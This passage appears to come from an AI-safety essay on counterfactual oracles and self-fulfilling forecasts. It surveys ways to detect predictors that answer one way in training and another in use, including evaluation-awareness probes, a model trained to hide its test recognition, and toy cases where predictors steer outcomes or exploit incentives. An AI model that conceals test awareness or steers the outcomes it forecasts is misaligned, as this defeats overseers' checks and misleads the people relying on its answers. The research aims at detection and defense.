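Operators can also ask the oracle about the situation its answers describe, using a question whose answer differs between the candidate worlds. They could ask, "Will investors read another oracle's forecast of company 20's profit this quarter?" The probability is zero in a world without forecasts and 90% in the erased episodes of one of two oracles with separate draws. If the oracle answers 90%, investors have no forecast in one erased episode in ten, and the mixture formula gives a profit of 9.52. An answer of 50% would give 7.29. If the operators know how strongly investors react, they can therefore estimate the distortion without waiting years for joint erasures.

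"Will anyone act on this forecast?" is ambiguous, because "this forecast" might mean the answer to the side question itself, which has its own draw. It is safer to name the forecast and its date. The operators should also prefer questions that a machine can score in erased episodes, such as how many people downloaded a report. If nothing ever scores the side answer, training doesn't reward the network for getting it right.

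A correct side answer may still have no connection to the main one. The Othello networks that Vafa and colleagues studied predicted legal moves well but often reconstructed the wrong board. An oracle could also learn about downloads and profits separately, without combining them into one model of the quarter. Asking for a single joint forecast of downloads and profits, scored against both outcomes, connects the two answers. In the example with two oracles, a well-trained network would give a 90% chance that investors read the other forecast, with an average profit of 9.91, and a 10% chance that they don't, with a profit of 6.

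### Planted questions

With real companies, nobody knows the right answer for each candidate world, so operators can instead write small questions whose outcomes they control. Suppose a machine pays 6 if an erasure hides the answer and 4.2 + 0.6o if it reads the answer o, and the question states this rule. The payouts involve no chance, so a single answer is informative. A predictor that answers 6 is predicting the payout when its answer is erased. One that answers 10.5 is predicting the payout when the machine reads its answer, and one that answers 9.52 is predicting the average payout before a draw that erases one answer in ten. If the predictor answers 7.8, it is probably assuming that the machine reads another oracle's answer of 6.

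Bengio and colleagues suggest creating toy cases in which publishing a prediction affects the outcome it predicts, and adding the results to the training data so that their predictor learns the effects of publishing. Operators who do this should keep some types of toy case out of training so that they still have an independent test.

Some faults appear only over several rounds. Training on erased episodes gives an oracle no benefit from the effects of its current answer, but an answer that people read this week could make next week's erased outcome easier to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built two small tests of whether a training method leads a system to use opportunities like this.

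In one test, the predictor forecasts two random numbers each round. Both have a mean of zero, so the best forecast for each is 0. But if the predictor forecasts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number doesn't vary in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, always forecasting just over 0.5 for the second adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error per round and removes 1. Predictors trained with ordinary gradient descent kept forecasting near 0. The researchers then kept the same loss function but added population-based training, which trains many copies side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, this often produced predictors that forecast more than 0.5 for the second number.

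In the other test, an agent can cooperate, which lowers its present reward by 0.5 and raises its reward in the next round by 1. An agent trained to value only its present reward should never cooperate. A Q-learning agent, which estimates each action's value from the rewards that came with it, still cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. The agent usually repeated its previous action, so it credited cooperation with rewards that earlier cooperation had produced. An oracle trained by reinforcement learning could make the same mistake if this week's answer resembles last week's.

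Krueger and colleagues also tried to remedy this by rotating the learners among copies of the environment, so that none of them benefited from its own earlier actions. This worked well in both tests, although with ten learners and very frequent replacement, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training changed the users more than ordinary training did, but only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. An oracle that passes such a test while it is weak may therefore fail after it improves.

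In a different toy case from Bengio and colleagues, checking accuracy can't reveal that a predictor is steering the outcome. A token moves one step up or down a line, and the chance that it moves up equals the published forecast, within limits of 25% and 75%. Any forecast in that range is therefore accurate. A predictor could keep the token near 5 by forecasting 75% whenever it is below 5 and 25% whenever it is above, and every forecast would be accurate. But the line is symmetric around 0, so a predictor with no preference about where the token goes should give chances at 3 and −3 that add up to 100%. This one gives 75% at both. A predictor that pulled the token towards 0 would pass this test, because that pull is symmetric too. Bengio and colleagues concede that such preferences are hard to test for from outside, because testers first have to find a symmetry that would expose them.

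Current language models are good at telling tests from real use, so an oracle could recognize any planted question as a test and answer 6 for the machine but 10.5 for a real company. Passing such a test is therefore weaker evidence than failing it.

### Checking answers against each other

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, test whether a language model can undo a supposition. The model answers a question, answers it again after a change, and then answers it a third time after reversing the change. Its first and third answers should match, which the paper calls double counterfactual consistency. For company 20, the operators might ask:

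1. What will the company earn if nobody reads a forecast? The right answer is 6.
2. Suppose investors read a forecast of 10. The right answer is now 10.2.
3. Suppose an erasure hides that forecast after all. The answer should return to 6.

If the third answer is 8, the predictor has kept part of the investors' reaction in a world where they had nothing to react to. But a predictor that answers 10.5, 10.2 and 10.5 is perfectly consistent while describing the wrong world. Lin and colleagues consider it an advantage that their measure is separate from accuracy. Most of the six open-weight models they tested were more accurate than consistent on school mathematics, perhaps because they had memorised the problems. On questions about short computer programs, the models were generally more consistent than accurate.

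A mismatch can also result from a simple error. In one example, the model Phi-4 reversed the change incorrectly, and a smaller Llama model repeated the change instead of reversing it. The automatic check compares text, so it may also count the same number in two formats as a mismatch. A match can be misleading too, because a model that gives all three answers in one response can copy its first answer. Operators can prevent this by asking in three separate conversations and passing on only the previous answer.

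Checking whether the oracle's answers are logically consistent takes less effort. Bengio and colleagues recommend pairs of questions that differ in one respect, including paraphrases, translations, and statements that imply or contradict each other. If company 20 pays 25% tax and the oracle predicts a profit of 6, it should predict 1.50 in tax. A tax forecast of 2.38 corresponds to a profit of 9.52, so the two answers describe different worlds. The check doesn't show which of those worlds, if either, is the intended one.

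### Reading the network's activations

A switching predictor needs an internal signal of whether people will read its answer. Researchers look for such signals with probes, simple formulas (usually weighted sums) that estimate a property from a network's activations. The closest published results concern whether a language model represents its situation as a test or as real use.

Across 35 models in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), the best probe distinguished test prompts from other prompts with an AUC of 0.86, and the signal was typically strongest near the middle of the network. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) got an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer of each of six models. Both studies took the correct label from the prompt, so a probe could score well by recognising the style of test questions, regardless of what the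 model had concluded about them.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* is a stricter trial. Its researchers trained the model Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, and to leave the subject out of its reasoning. The symbol shows what the model had concluded about each prompt. They then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before the model wrote it, using three methods:

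| Method | How it works | Best median AUC over four sets of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | Weighted sums of activations | 0.661 |
| Jacobian Lens | Translates activations into words that the model is inclined to produce | 0.717 |
| Activation Oracle | A copy of the model, trained to answer questions about activations | 0.632 |

An AUC of 0.717 means that 28% of pairs are ranked the wrong way round. If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, an alarm with a 5% false-positive rate would catch only about 20% of the real cases. These figures probably overstate performance, because each is the best of many variants tested on the same prompts. One linear probe reached an AUC of 0.93 on a set of reasoning puzzles but did no better than chance on real conversations. On the puzzles, checking only whether the prompt began with "Answer" or "Make" predicted the symbol with an AUC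 of 0.973.

The symbol is also an imperfect label. In tasks that required tools, the model rarely wrote the symbol, even after the researchers told it that it was being evaluated. Still, if probes do this badly on a model that reacts to obvious cues, operators shouldn't expect them to find a well-hidden signal in an oracle.

### Readable features that do nothing

Even if a probe finds "people will read this answer" in an oracle's activations, the oracle's answer may not depend on that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, explains that a probe may detect something that only correlates with the property, and that later layers may never use the information. A flexible enough probe can even succeed by fitting noise.

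Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, work out how this happens with the most common kind of probe. They split the activations into uncorrelated directions. The probe gives each direction the weight

w = c/(v + λ/n),

where c is the direction's covariance with the property, v is its variance, n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights. Ordinary least squares has no penalty, so λ is 0. Take 10,000 examples and a property with a standard deviation of 1. A direction that the network really uses might have v = 1 and c = 0.5, so its weight is 0.5. An idle direction with a standard deviation of only 0.01 has v = 0.0001, and by chance c will typically be about 0.0001 as well, so its weight is about 1. The probe relies more on the idle direction than on the real one. With a penalty of λ = 100, the weights become 0.495 and 0.01.

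They checked this on a small transformer that predicts symbols from a process with three hidden states. To predict well, it has to track how likely each state is, much as an oracle might track who will read its answer. The unpenalised probe read these probabilities with a squared error of 0.0001, compared with 0.004 for the penalised one. But the unpenalised probe had found directions that the network hardly used. When the researchers used it to change the network's belief, the predictions missed the right values by 0.214, compared with only 0.002 when they used the penalised probe.

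The same happened with people's birth years in the model Llama-2-7B. Replacing one person's value with another's along the unpenalised direction was no more accurate at changing the predicted decade than doing nothing, while doing so along the penalised direction cut the error by about half. Emneby and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the penalty by how well interventions work.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truthfulness in the model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They split the model's activations into thousands of features and found that only about 12% of the features most important to the probe were also among those to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing these shared features flipped up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing an equal number that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing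 random ones flipped 1%. On statements not used to choose the features, the difference was much smaller, at 12.2% against 8.5%. The flips also did not make the model more truthful. In one sample, 86 answers changed from true to false and only 4 from false to true.

A failed probe doesn't rule out an influence either. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image networks that count objects. Swapping some activations in the middle layers changed the predicted count, although probes could recover little about the count from those activations.

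### Changing what the predictor takes to be true

The better test is therefore to change the suspected belief and see whether the answer changes. Researchers can do this by adding a probe's direction to the model's activations (steering) or by telling the model something about its situation. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, telling the model had a larger effect. The model wrote its symbol on 99.7% of questions from a general knowledge test. Telling it in the prompt that this was not an evaluation reduced the rate to 0.1%, while steering reduced it only to 90.6%. On a set of harmful requests, telling the model that it was being evaluated raised the rate from 5% to 94.3%, while steering raised it to 40.8%.

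Operators could try both methods on the machine that pays 6 or 4.2 + 0.6o. They would first state in the question that people will read the answer, then steer the activations in the corresponding direction, with random directions as a control. If the answer moves from 6 towards 10.5, the predictor can switch. If it stays at 6, the predictor may be steady, or the operators may have steered too weakly or along a direction that doesn't affect the answer. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* found that changing behaviour took strong steering across several layers. But too much steering can break a model, and one that Heidari and colleagues steered began to return empty responses.

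Successfully steering a network also doesn't show what it does without steering. Heidari and colleagues steered models into talking about being tested. But without steering, the probe's score had almost no correlation with whether a model mentioned a test, and in four of the six models a random direction predicted this as well as the probe did.

A predictor that aims to describe the unread world may correctly represent that people will read its answer and still answer 6, so the belief itself is not a fault. The operators should worry only if changing the belief changes the answer. An oracle may also answer 9.52 because a second oracle's forecasts reached investors during the first oracle's erased episodes. That oracle may have no suspicious belief to find, since it only needs to have learned the average profit.

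## Can designers specify the world instead of leaving it to the data?

If an oracle answers 9.52 because investors in its training episodes were reading someone else's forecasts, it has learned those episodes correctly. Designers who wanted the answer 6 can try to change the episodes, or they can specify the hypothetical world they mean. Several proposals take the second approach, but all of them still need a network to learn how people behave in that world.

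### A second copy of the world

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) represents safety proposals as diagrams in which arrows show what influences what. Squares stand for the system's decisions and diamonds for the reward it tries to maximise. If people read the system's answers, one arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world and another from that state to the reward. The system can then increase its reward by giving answers that change the world, which is how self-fulfilling forecasts arise.

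The design of the counterfactual oracle uses a twin network, a kind of diagram introduced by Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl in 1994 that contains two copies of the world. People read the answer and react to it in the actual copy, but nobody reads it in the counterfactual copy. The reward depends only on the answer and on how the counterfactual copy turns out. No arrow leads from the answer to the state of the counterfactual copy, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing anybody.

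The two copies of a twin network share their background causes. For example, one version of company 20 earns 8 with a large order and 4 without one. The order appears once in the diagram, with arrows to the profit in both copies. If the order arrives, the company earns 8 in the copy where nobody reads the forecast and 0.7 × 8 + 0.6 × 6 = 9.2 in the copy where people read a forecast of 6. The diagram therefore defines the unread world exactly, even for a single company.

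The training algorithm never receives the diagram, though. Somebody still has to find out what companies earn in the second copy, and the only measurements come from erased episodes. Everitt and colleagues point out that a diagram is accurate only if its arrows match the effects of outside interventions. If one erased answer in ten leaks to investors, the diagram is missing an arrow, and the network learns 6.19 even if the designers drew the rest correctly.

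They also assume a system that already knows the framework it is in and acts as if it were maximising the reward in the diagram. They need this assumption to infer incentives from the arrows, but it leaves open whether training produces such a system. A switching predictor, which answers 6 in training and 10.5 in use, gets the same training reward as a steady one.

### Erasing the answer inside a model

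*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* defines its oracle with two diagrams, one of a learning world and one of a planning world. The learning world is the real one, where the oracle shows answers on a screen and records each situation, what the screen showed and what happened next. A learning algorithm turns this record into a model that predicts the next situation from the present one. The planning world is a simulation that the computer builds from the model whenever someone asks a question. In the simulation, the screen stays blank whatever the oracle decides. The oracle looks for the answer that would best predict what happens two steps later in the simulation, then displays it on the real screen.

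If designers specify the world, operators never have to withhold an answer from a real user, and designers can change more than what the screen shows. Holtman describes models that keep a readable list of the objects in the world, so that an engineer can add or remove some before the simulation starts. In one of his examples, the engineer adds a protective barrier around an AI agent's computer, which saves the cost of building a real one. Designers of an oracle could use the same method to delete a rival firm's oracle or a bank's trading model, which they can't switch off in reality. A few deletions might even be enough to produce a world without any oracles, for which Rubi and Johannes know of no training method.

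The simulation would still have to predict how people behave when they see no forecast. Suppose the record contains only episodes with a forecast on the screen, and the model has correctly learned that company 20 earns 4.2 plus 0.6 times the forecast. If the software represents a blank screen as a forecast of zero, the simulated company earns 4.2 instead of the 6 it would earn with no forecast. An engineer who inspected the planning world would find the screen correctly blank, because the mistake is in how the simulated investors respond to it.

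Holtman asks only for a "reasonable" learner, one whose model is close enough to the real world by a standard suited to the application. If that standard is a test on recorded episodes, a model can pass it and still be wrong about blank screens. Larger edits take the simulation further from the recorded episodes. A modern neural network also has no list of objects to edit unless someone builds one. An engineer who deletes "the rival oracle" from such a list has to trust that nothing else in the model still reflects that oracle's influence.

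### A simpler answer in place of the oracle's

Rubi and Johannes suggested supposing that people read a fixed answer from a simpler system, rather than no answer, so that they have less reason to look for another oracle. This also ends the regress in which oracles predict other oracles, because the fixed answer doesn't depend on anyone's prediction.

If investors read a simple answer of s, company 20 earns 4.2 + 0.6s. If the simple system gives every company 12.5, the average profit of all 26 when nobody reads a forecast, the oracle answers 11.7. When the operators publish this, the company earns 11.22, so the oracle is off by 0.48, while an oracle that described the unread world was off by 1.8. This is partly luck, since 12.5 is fairly close to 10.5, the forecast that would come true if published. With a simple answer of zero, the oracle would answer 4.2 and the company would earn 6.72,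 an error of 2.52.

The designers' choice of s therefore matters a great deal. Rubi and Johannes expect that specifying a particular simple system could be quite easy, but they don't say which one to use. They warn against giving the oracle any control over s, because an oracle that could choose s could make almost any answer correct. They also doubt that "counterfactual" is the best word for this design, and prefer to see it as making imperfect predictions about the real world.

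If operators sometimes publish the simple answer to get training episodes, investors may notice that every company gets the same figure. If investors learn to ignore it, these episodes will end in a profit near 6, and the network will learn the unread world after all.

Rubi and Johannes also mention the option of describing the hypothetical world in the input of a generative model, such as a language model, and letting the model continue from there. They expect this to work only if the model generalises in the desired way. Scientist AI, a project of the non-profit LawZero, builds its training method around questions that state their own suppositions.

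### Putting the intervention into the question

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, describe the idea without mathematics. During training, the predictor only gets questions of the form "how likely would this event be if you answered q?", for various values of q. It may know that it would really give a different answer. Bengio and colleagues write such a question as

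Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)).

Here y is a statement that may be true or false, x is the context, and Q is the trained predictor's estimate. Q̃ is the answer the system releases, which can differ from Q and is either a number or a special value that means "no prediction". The notation do(...) is Pearl's intervention.

Their predictor gives probabilities of statements, but the same form works for company 20's profit. The right answer is 6 if the question contains do(no prediction), 7.8 if it contains do(forecast = 6), and 10.5 if it contains do(forecast = 10.5). One predictor can answer questions about all three worlds, and whoever writes the question chooses the world.

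The notation also distinguishes two worlds that are easy to confuse. In the first, the system withholds one answer and releases its others as usual. Erased episodes show this world when a separate random draw decides whether each answer is erased. In the second, the system withholds every answer it would ever give. Bengio and colleagues use both worlds to define the harm that a system adds. Other firms' oracles remain in both worlds, and Bengio and colleagues leave the interaction of several such predictors to future work.

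A separate program, the Scaffold, decides what to publish. It looks for a forecast that the predictor would still endorse after publication:

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)).

For company 20 the solution is 10.5, so this system normally publishes forecasts about a world in which people read them. When several forecasts satisfy the equation, the Scaffold has to choose by explicit, auditable rules, such as picking the one with the lowest predicted harm. When none does, it can publish the one that comes closest to satisfying it.

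### Teaching the predictor what do(...) means

A published forecast normally carries information about its subject. Someone who sees a low forecast for a company may infer that the company has lost an order. Under do(forecast = 2), the number is set from outside, so it is no evidence about the order and can only affect what happens afterwards. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that adding do(...) to a question changes the predictor's estimates of future events but not of past ones.

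They suggest teaching this by showing the predictor examples written with do(...), which a program could generate from small causal models. In the earlier example with three variables, Z averaged 4.5 when Y happened to be 3, but averaged 3 when someone set Y to 3. A predictor that treated do(Y = 3) as an observation would answer 4.5 and be off by 1.5. The toy cases in which a published prediction affects its own outcome serve the same purpose.

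The training data also separate claims from facts. If an analyst wrote in March that company 20 would earn 6, the dataset records that the analyst wrote this in March, which is an event with its own causes and effects. That the company earned 6 is a separate statement, and the predictor has to estimate whether it is true.

The dataset stays fixed during a training run. The outcomes of released answers can join it only as ordinary records for a later run. Training may simulate chains of events that include a published answer, but no learning signal may pass back through that answer into the predictor. An unflagged network that received such a signal settled at 8.66 for company 20, because a lower answer would also lower the profit. Blocking the signal stops training from favoring answers for their effect on profit, but it provides no information about how strongly investors react.

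The predictor's dataset can't contain any effects of its own answers, since it hasn't given any yet, so it has to learn about those effects from toy cases, other forecasters and earlier versions of the system. To apply this evidence to the predictor's own answers, Bengio and colleagues require every future event to follow the same causal mechanism as some past event. That helps only if the predictor picks the right past event. For example, if investors give an analyst's forecast half the weight they give the oracle's, a predictor that learned from analysts would answer 7.2 for do(forecast = 10), when the correct answer is 10.2.

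Records from earlier versions have a different weakness, which is that they may contain only one forecast for a company. If the last version always published 6 for company 20, each record pairs a forecast of 6 with a profit of 7.8. Three rules that fit these records give profits of 10.2, 13 and 7.8 for a forecast of 10. Relabelling the records as do(forecast = 6) doesn't help, because they still contain only that forecast. An ideal Bayesian predictor would divide its belief among the rules, based on what it assumed before seeing the data, and report the uncertainty. The paper suggests assumptions that favour short descriptions, and the shortest of the three rules is that the company always earns 7.8.

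### Does the notation mean what its authors intend?

A neural network receives "do(" as a few characters of input, much like an erasure flag. It learns whatever meaning for them makes its answers fit the examples, whether or not that meaning matches Pearl's definition. Bengio and colleagues themselves call the semantic requirement the key one.

One argument is that good data will lead a predictor to the intended meaning of ordinary factual statements. The same words occur in measurements, paraphrases, translations and contradictions, and one shared meaning explains all of these more simply than separate meanings for each use. A predictor that interpreted the words differently would need extra complexity to fit the same data. The argument also applies fairly well to do(...). If the examples come from medicine, physics and markets, "set this variable, ignore its usual causes and keep its effects"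 is a short rule that fits them all.

However, networks don't always find the short rule. The transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained on planetary orbits predicted positions almost perfectly without learning Newton's law. In some examples, seeing and setting give the same answer, so those examples can't teach the difference. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) notes that this happens whenever someone simply hands the predictor a hypothetical report. The answers differ only when the predictor models the process that produces its own reports. Toy cases with randomly chosen forecasts would therefore not determine which meaning a capable system uses when it reasons about why it gave an answer.

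Even a perfect grasp of the notation may not give designers the world they intended. At the port, staff who expected a forecast and found it missing unloaded 87 ships, while staff who had never expected one unloaded 92. The intervention do(no prediction) changes only what the system releases, so the staff still expect a forecast and the right answer is 87. A designer who wanted 92 would also have to specify that the staff expect no forecast, and the predictor would need evidence about ports where nobody expects one.

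Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet added expressions with do(...) to the formal language in which they define the predictor's target, although they sketch how to do so. They describe their assumptions about meaning as engineering premises that should be tested in any real system. Their accuracy claims hold in the limit of ample data and computation, and their safety argument does not cover harm from mistakes caused by too little data, such as a wrong estimate of investors' reactions. Fornasiere and colleagues also call it an open problem to ensure that the predictor evaluates "if you answered q" accurately.

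I can't see an easy way around one part of that problem.

Each published forecast q tests only the system's answer for that q. Publishing randomly varied forecasts would test more answers, but it would sometimes give people a number that differs from the system's own estimate.

### A reader is not in the unread world

Heitzig objects to forecasting a world in which nobody reads the answer. Someone who asks an oracle a question knows that they will read the answer, so they know that the assumption "nobody learns this answer" will be false. If the outcome depends on what the reader comes to believe, the forecast describes a different world from the one the reader is in.

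The objection is explicitly aimed at *The Scientist AI*, among others, but Fornasiere and colleagues propose questions that suppose the system gives a particular answer, so these questions don't assume that nobody reads the answer. The objection applies more directly to the original counterfactual oracle, which learns only from answers that nobody reads.

In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, and it will affect how much money they put in and how hard everyone works. If no one reads an answer, the chance is 40%. By his formula, publishing 40% discourages people enough to lower the chance to about 31%, so a founder who takes 40% as her real chance is too optimistic by about 9 percentage points.

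Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each come true. The 80% forecast is unstable, because a slightly lower forecast starts a slide towards 10% and a slightly higher one starts a climb towards 90%. The founder's question gives an oracle no grounds for choosing among the three, so an oracle that picks one is making a decision about her company without any basis in her question. A capable system might learn to use that freedom to bring about outcomes it prefers. Heitzig accepts that answers influence people and wants to remove the oracle's choice.

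His oracle therefore reports a set of values, which must contain exactly the chances that can result when readers act on the whole set, any part of it or none of it. Heitzig proves that a smallest such set always exists, and the oracle has to report that one. Requiring only that the outcome fall inside the published set would still leave the oracle to choose, because the set containing only 10% and the set containing only 90% both pass, and "somewhere between 0% and 100%" always passes.

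The answer is easy to find if it has to be an unbroken range and two conditions hold. A higher forecast must never lower the chance of success, and the reaction to a range must never fall outside the reactions to the single values in it. The calculation starts from 40%, the chance of success when nobody acts on an answer. Publishing 40% would lead to 31%, and publishing 31% would lead to 23%. The next values are 17% and 14%, and the sequence approaches 10%, so the oracle reports "10% to 40%". For company 20, the same calculation starts at 6 and goes through 7.8 and 8.88 towards 10.5, so the oracle reports "6 to 10.5".

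In Heitzig's version of the example, a wide range unsettles the founder and pulls the chance back towards 40%, which breaks the second condition. If the answer can have gaps, it then consists of every value from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered single values up to 40%.

The range of 10% to 40% leaves out the 90% forecast, which would be correct if everyone believed it. Heitzig's second rule includes every self-consistent forecast, but its range of 10% to 90% is much less informative for the founder. Under the first rule, a small error in the starting point, which is the chance without an answer, can also change the advice completely. A starting point of 79% would give a range of 10% to 79%, while 81% would give 81% to 90%.

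That starting point is a forecast for a world in which the oracle declines to answer, so Heitzig's method still needs something very close to the unread forecast. It also needs the reaction to every value and range the oracle might publish. Heitzig would use a network to predict these reactions and a separate search to find the set, which fits the division between predictor and Scaffold. The network could train with an ordinary proper scoring rule, because it predicts a single probability for each hypothetical report. Heitzig lists one open question about this training, which is how the network should learn about reports that nobody publishes.

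### Which world suits which use?

A forecast of what would happen if nobody read it can be useful to a reader who knows that this is what it describes. Holtman pointed out that people hope to make risk forecasts false. For example, "You will hit the tree" is a good warning even though the driver who hears it will steer away.

In the alarm simulation by Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, the risk is 60% if nobody reads the forecast. Publishing that figure makes staff step in, so the forecast is useful even though it turns out wrong. No published forecast comes true in this simulation. A Scaffold that published the forecast closest to the resulting risk would choose 50%, which misses by only 10 percentage points. But staff act only on forecasts above 50%, so the risk would stay at 60%. A rule that also weighed harm, which Bengio and colleagues allow, would avoid this. A range of 0% to 60% would be correct,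 but staff would have to work out for themselves that the risk is 60% if they do nothing.

Unread forecasts are also useful as baselines. Before the Scaffold in Scientist AI releases an answer, it compares the predicted chance of a specified harm if it publishes the answer with the chance if it doesn't. It measures the difference in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). If publication would raise the chance from 1% to 2%, the log-odds would rise by 0.70, and the Scaffold would withhold the answer if its threshold were 0.70 or lower. Bengio and colleagues note that this treats silence as the safe option, so a system whose silence is dangerous, such as a sepsis alarm, would need a separate analysis.

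Heitzig's objection holds for readers who want to know what will actually happen to them. An investor who reads 6 as a prediction of company 20's reported profit will be wrong by 1.8. These readers need a forecast that accounts for the effect of its own publication.

| What the reader wants to do | World to ask about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent a bad outcome | Nobody reads the forecast | 60% risk in the alarm case |
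| Plan for what happens after publication | People read this forecast | 10.5 for company 20, or a range of 6 to 10.5 |
| Measure what a published forecast changed | Both of the above worlds, with the forecast that was published | 7.8 after a forecast of 6, compared with 6 |
| Choose a treatment | Someone gives the treatment, or withholds it | 10% risk with treatment, 60% without |

A regulator may want the warning while an investor wants the figure that will come true, so the operators might publish both. But investors would then react to both numbers. If they act on the average of the warning, 6, and the investor's figure, z, company 20 earns 4.2 + 0.6(6 + z)/2, and z comes true only at 8.57, well below 10.5. The 6 needs no correction, because it is a prediction for a quarter in which nobody sees either number.
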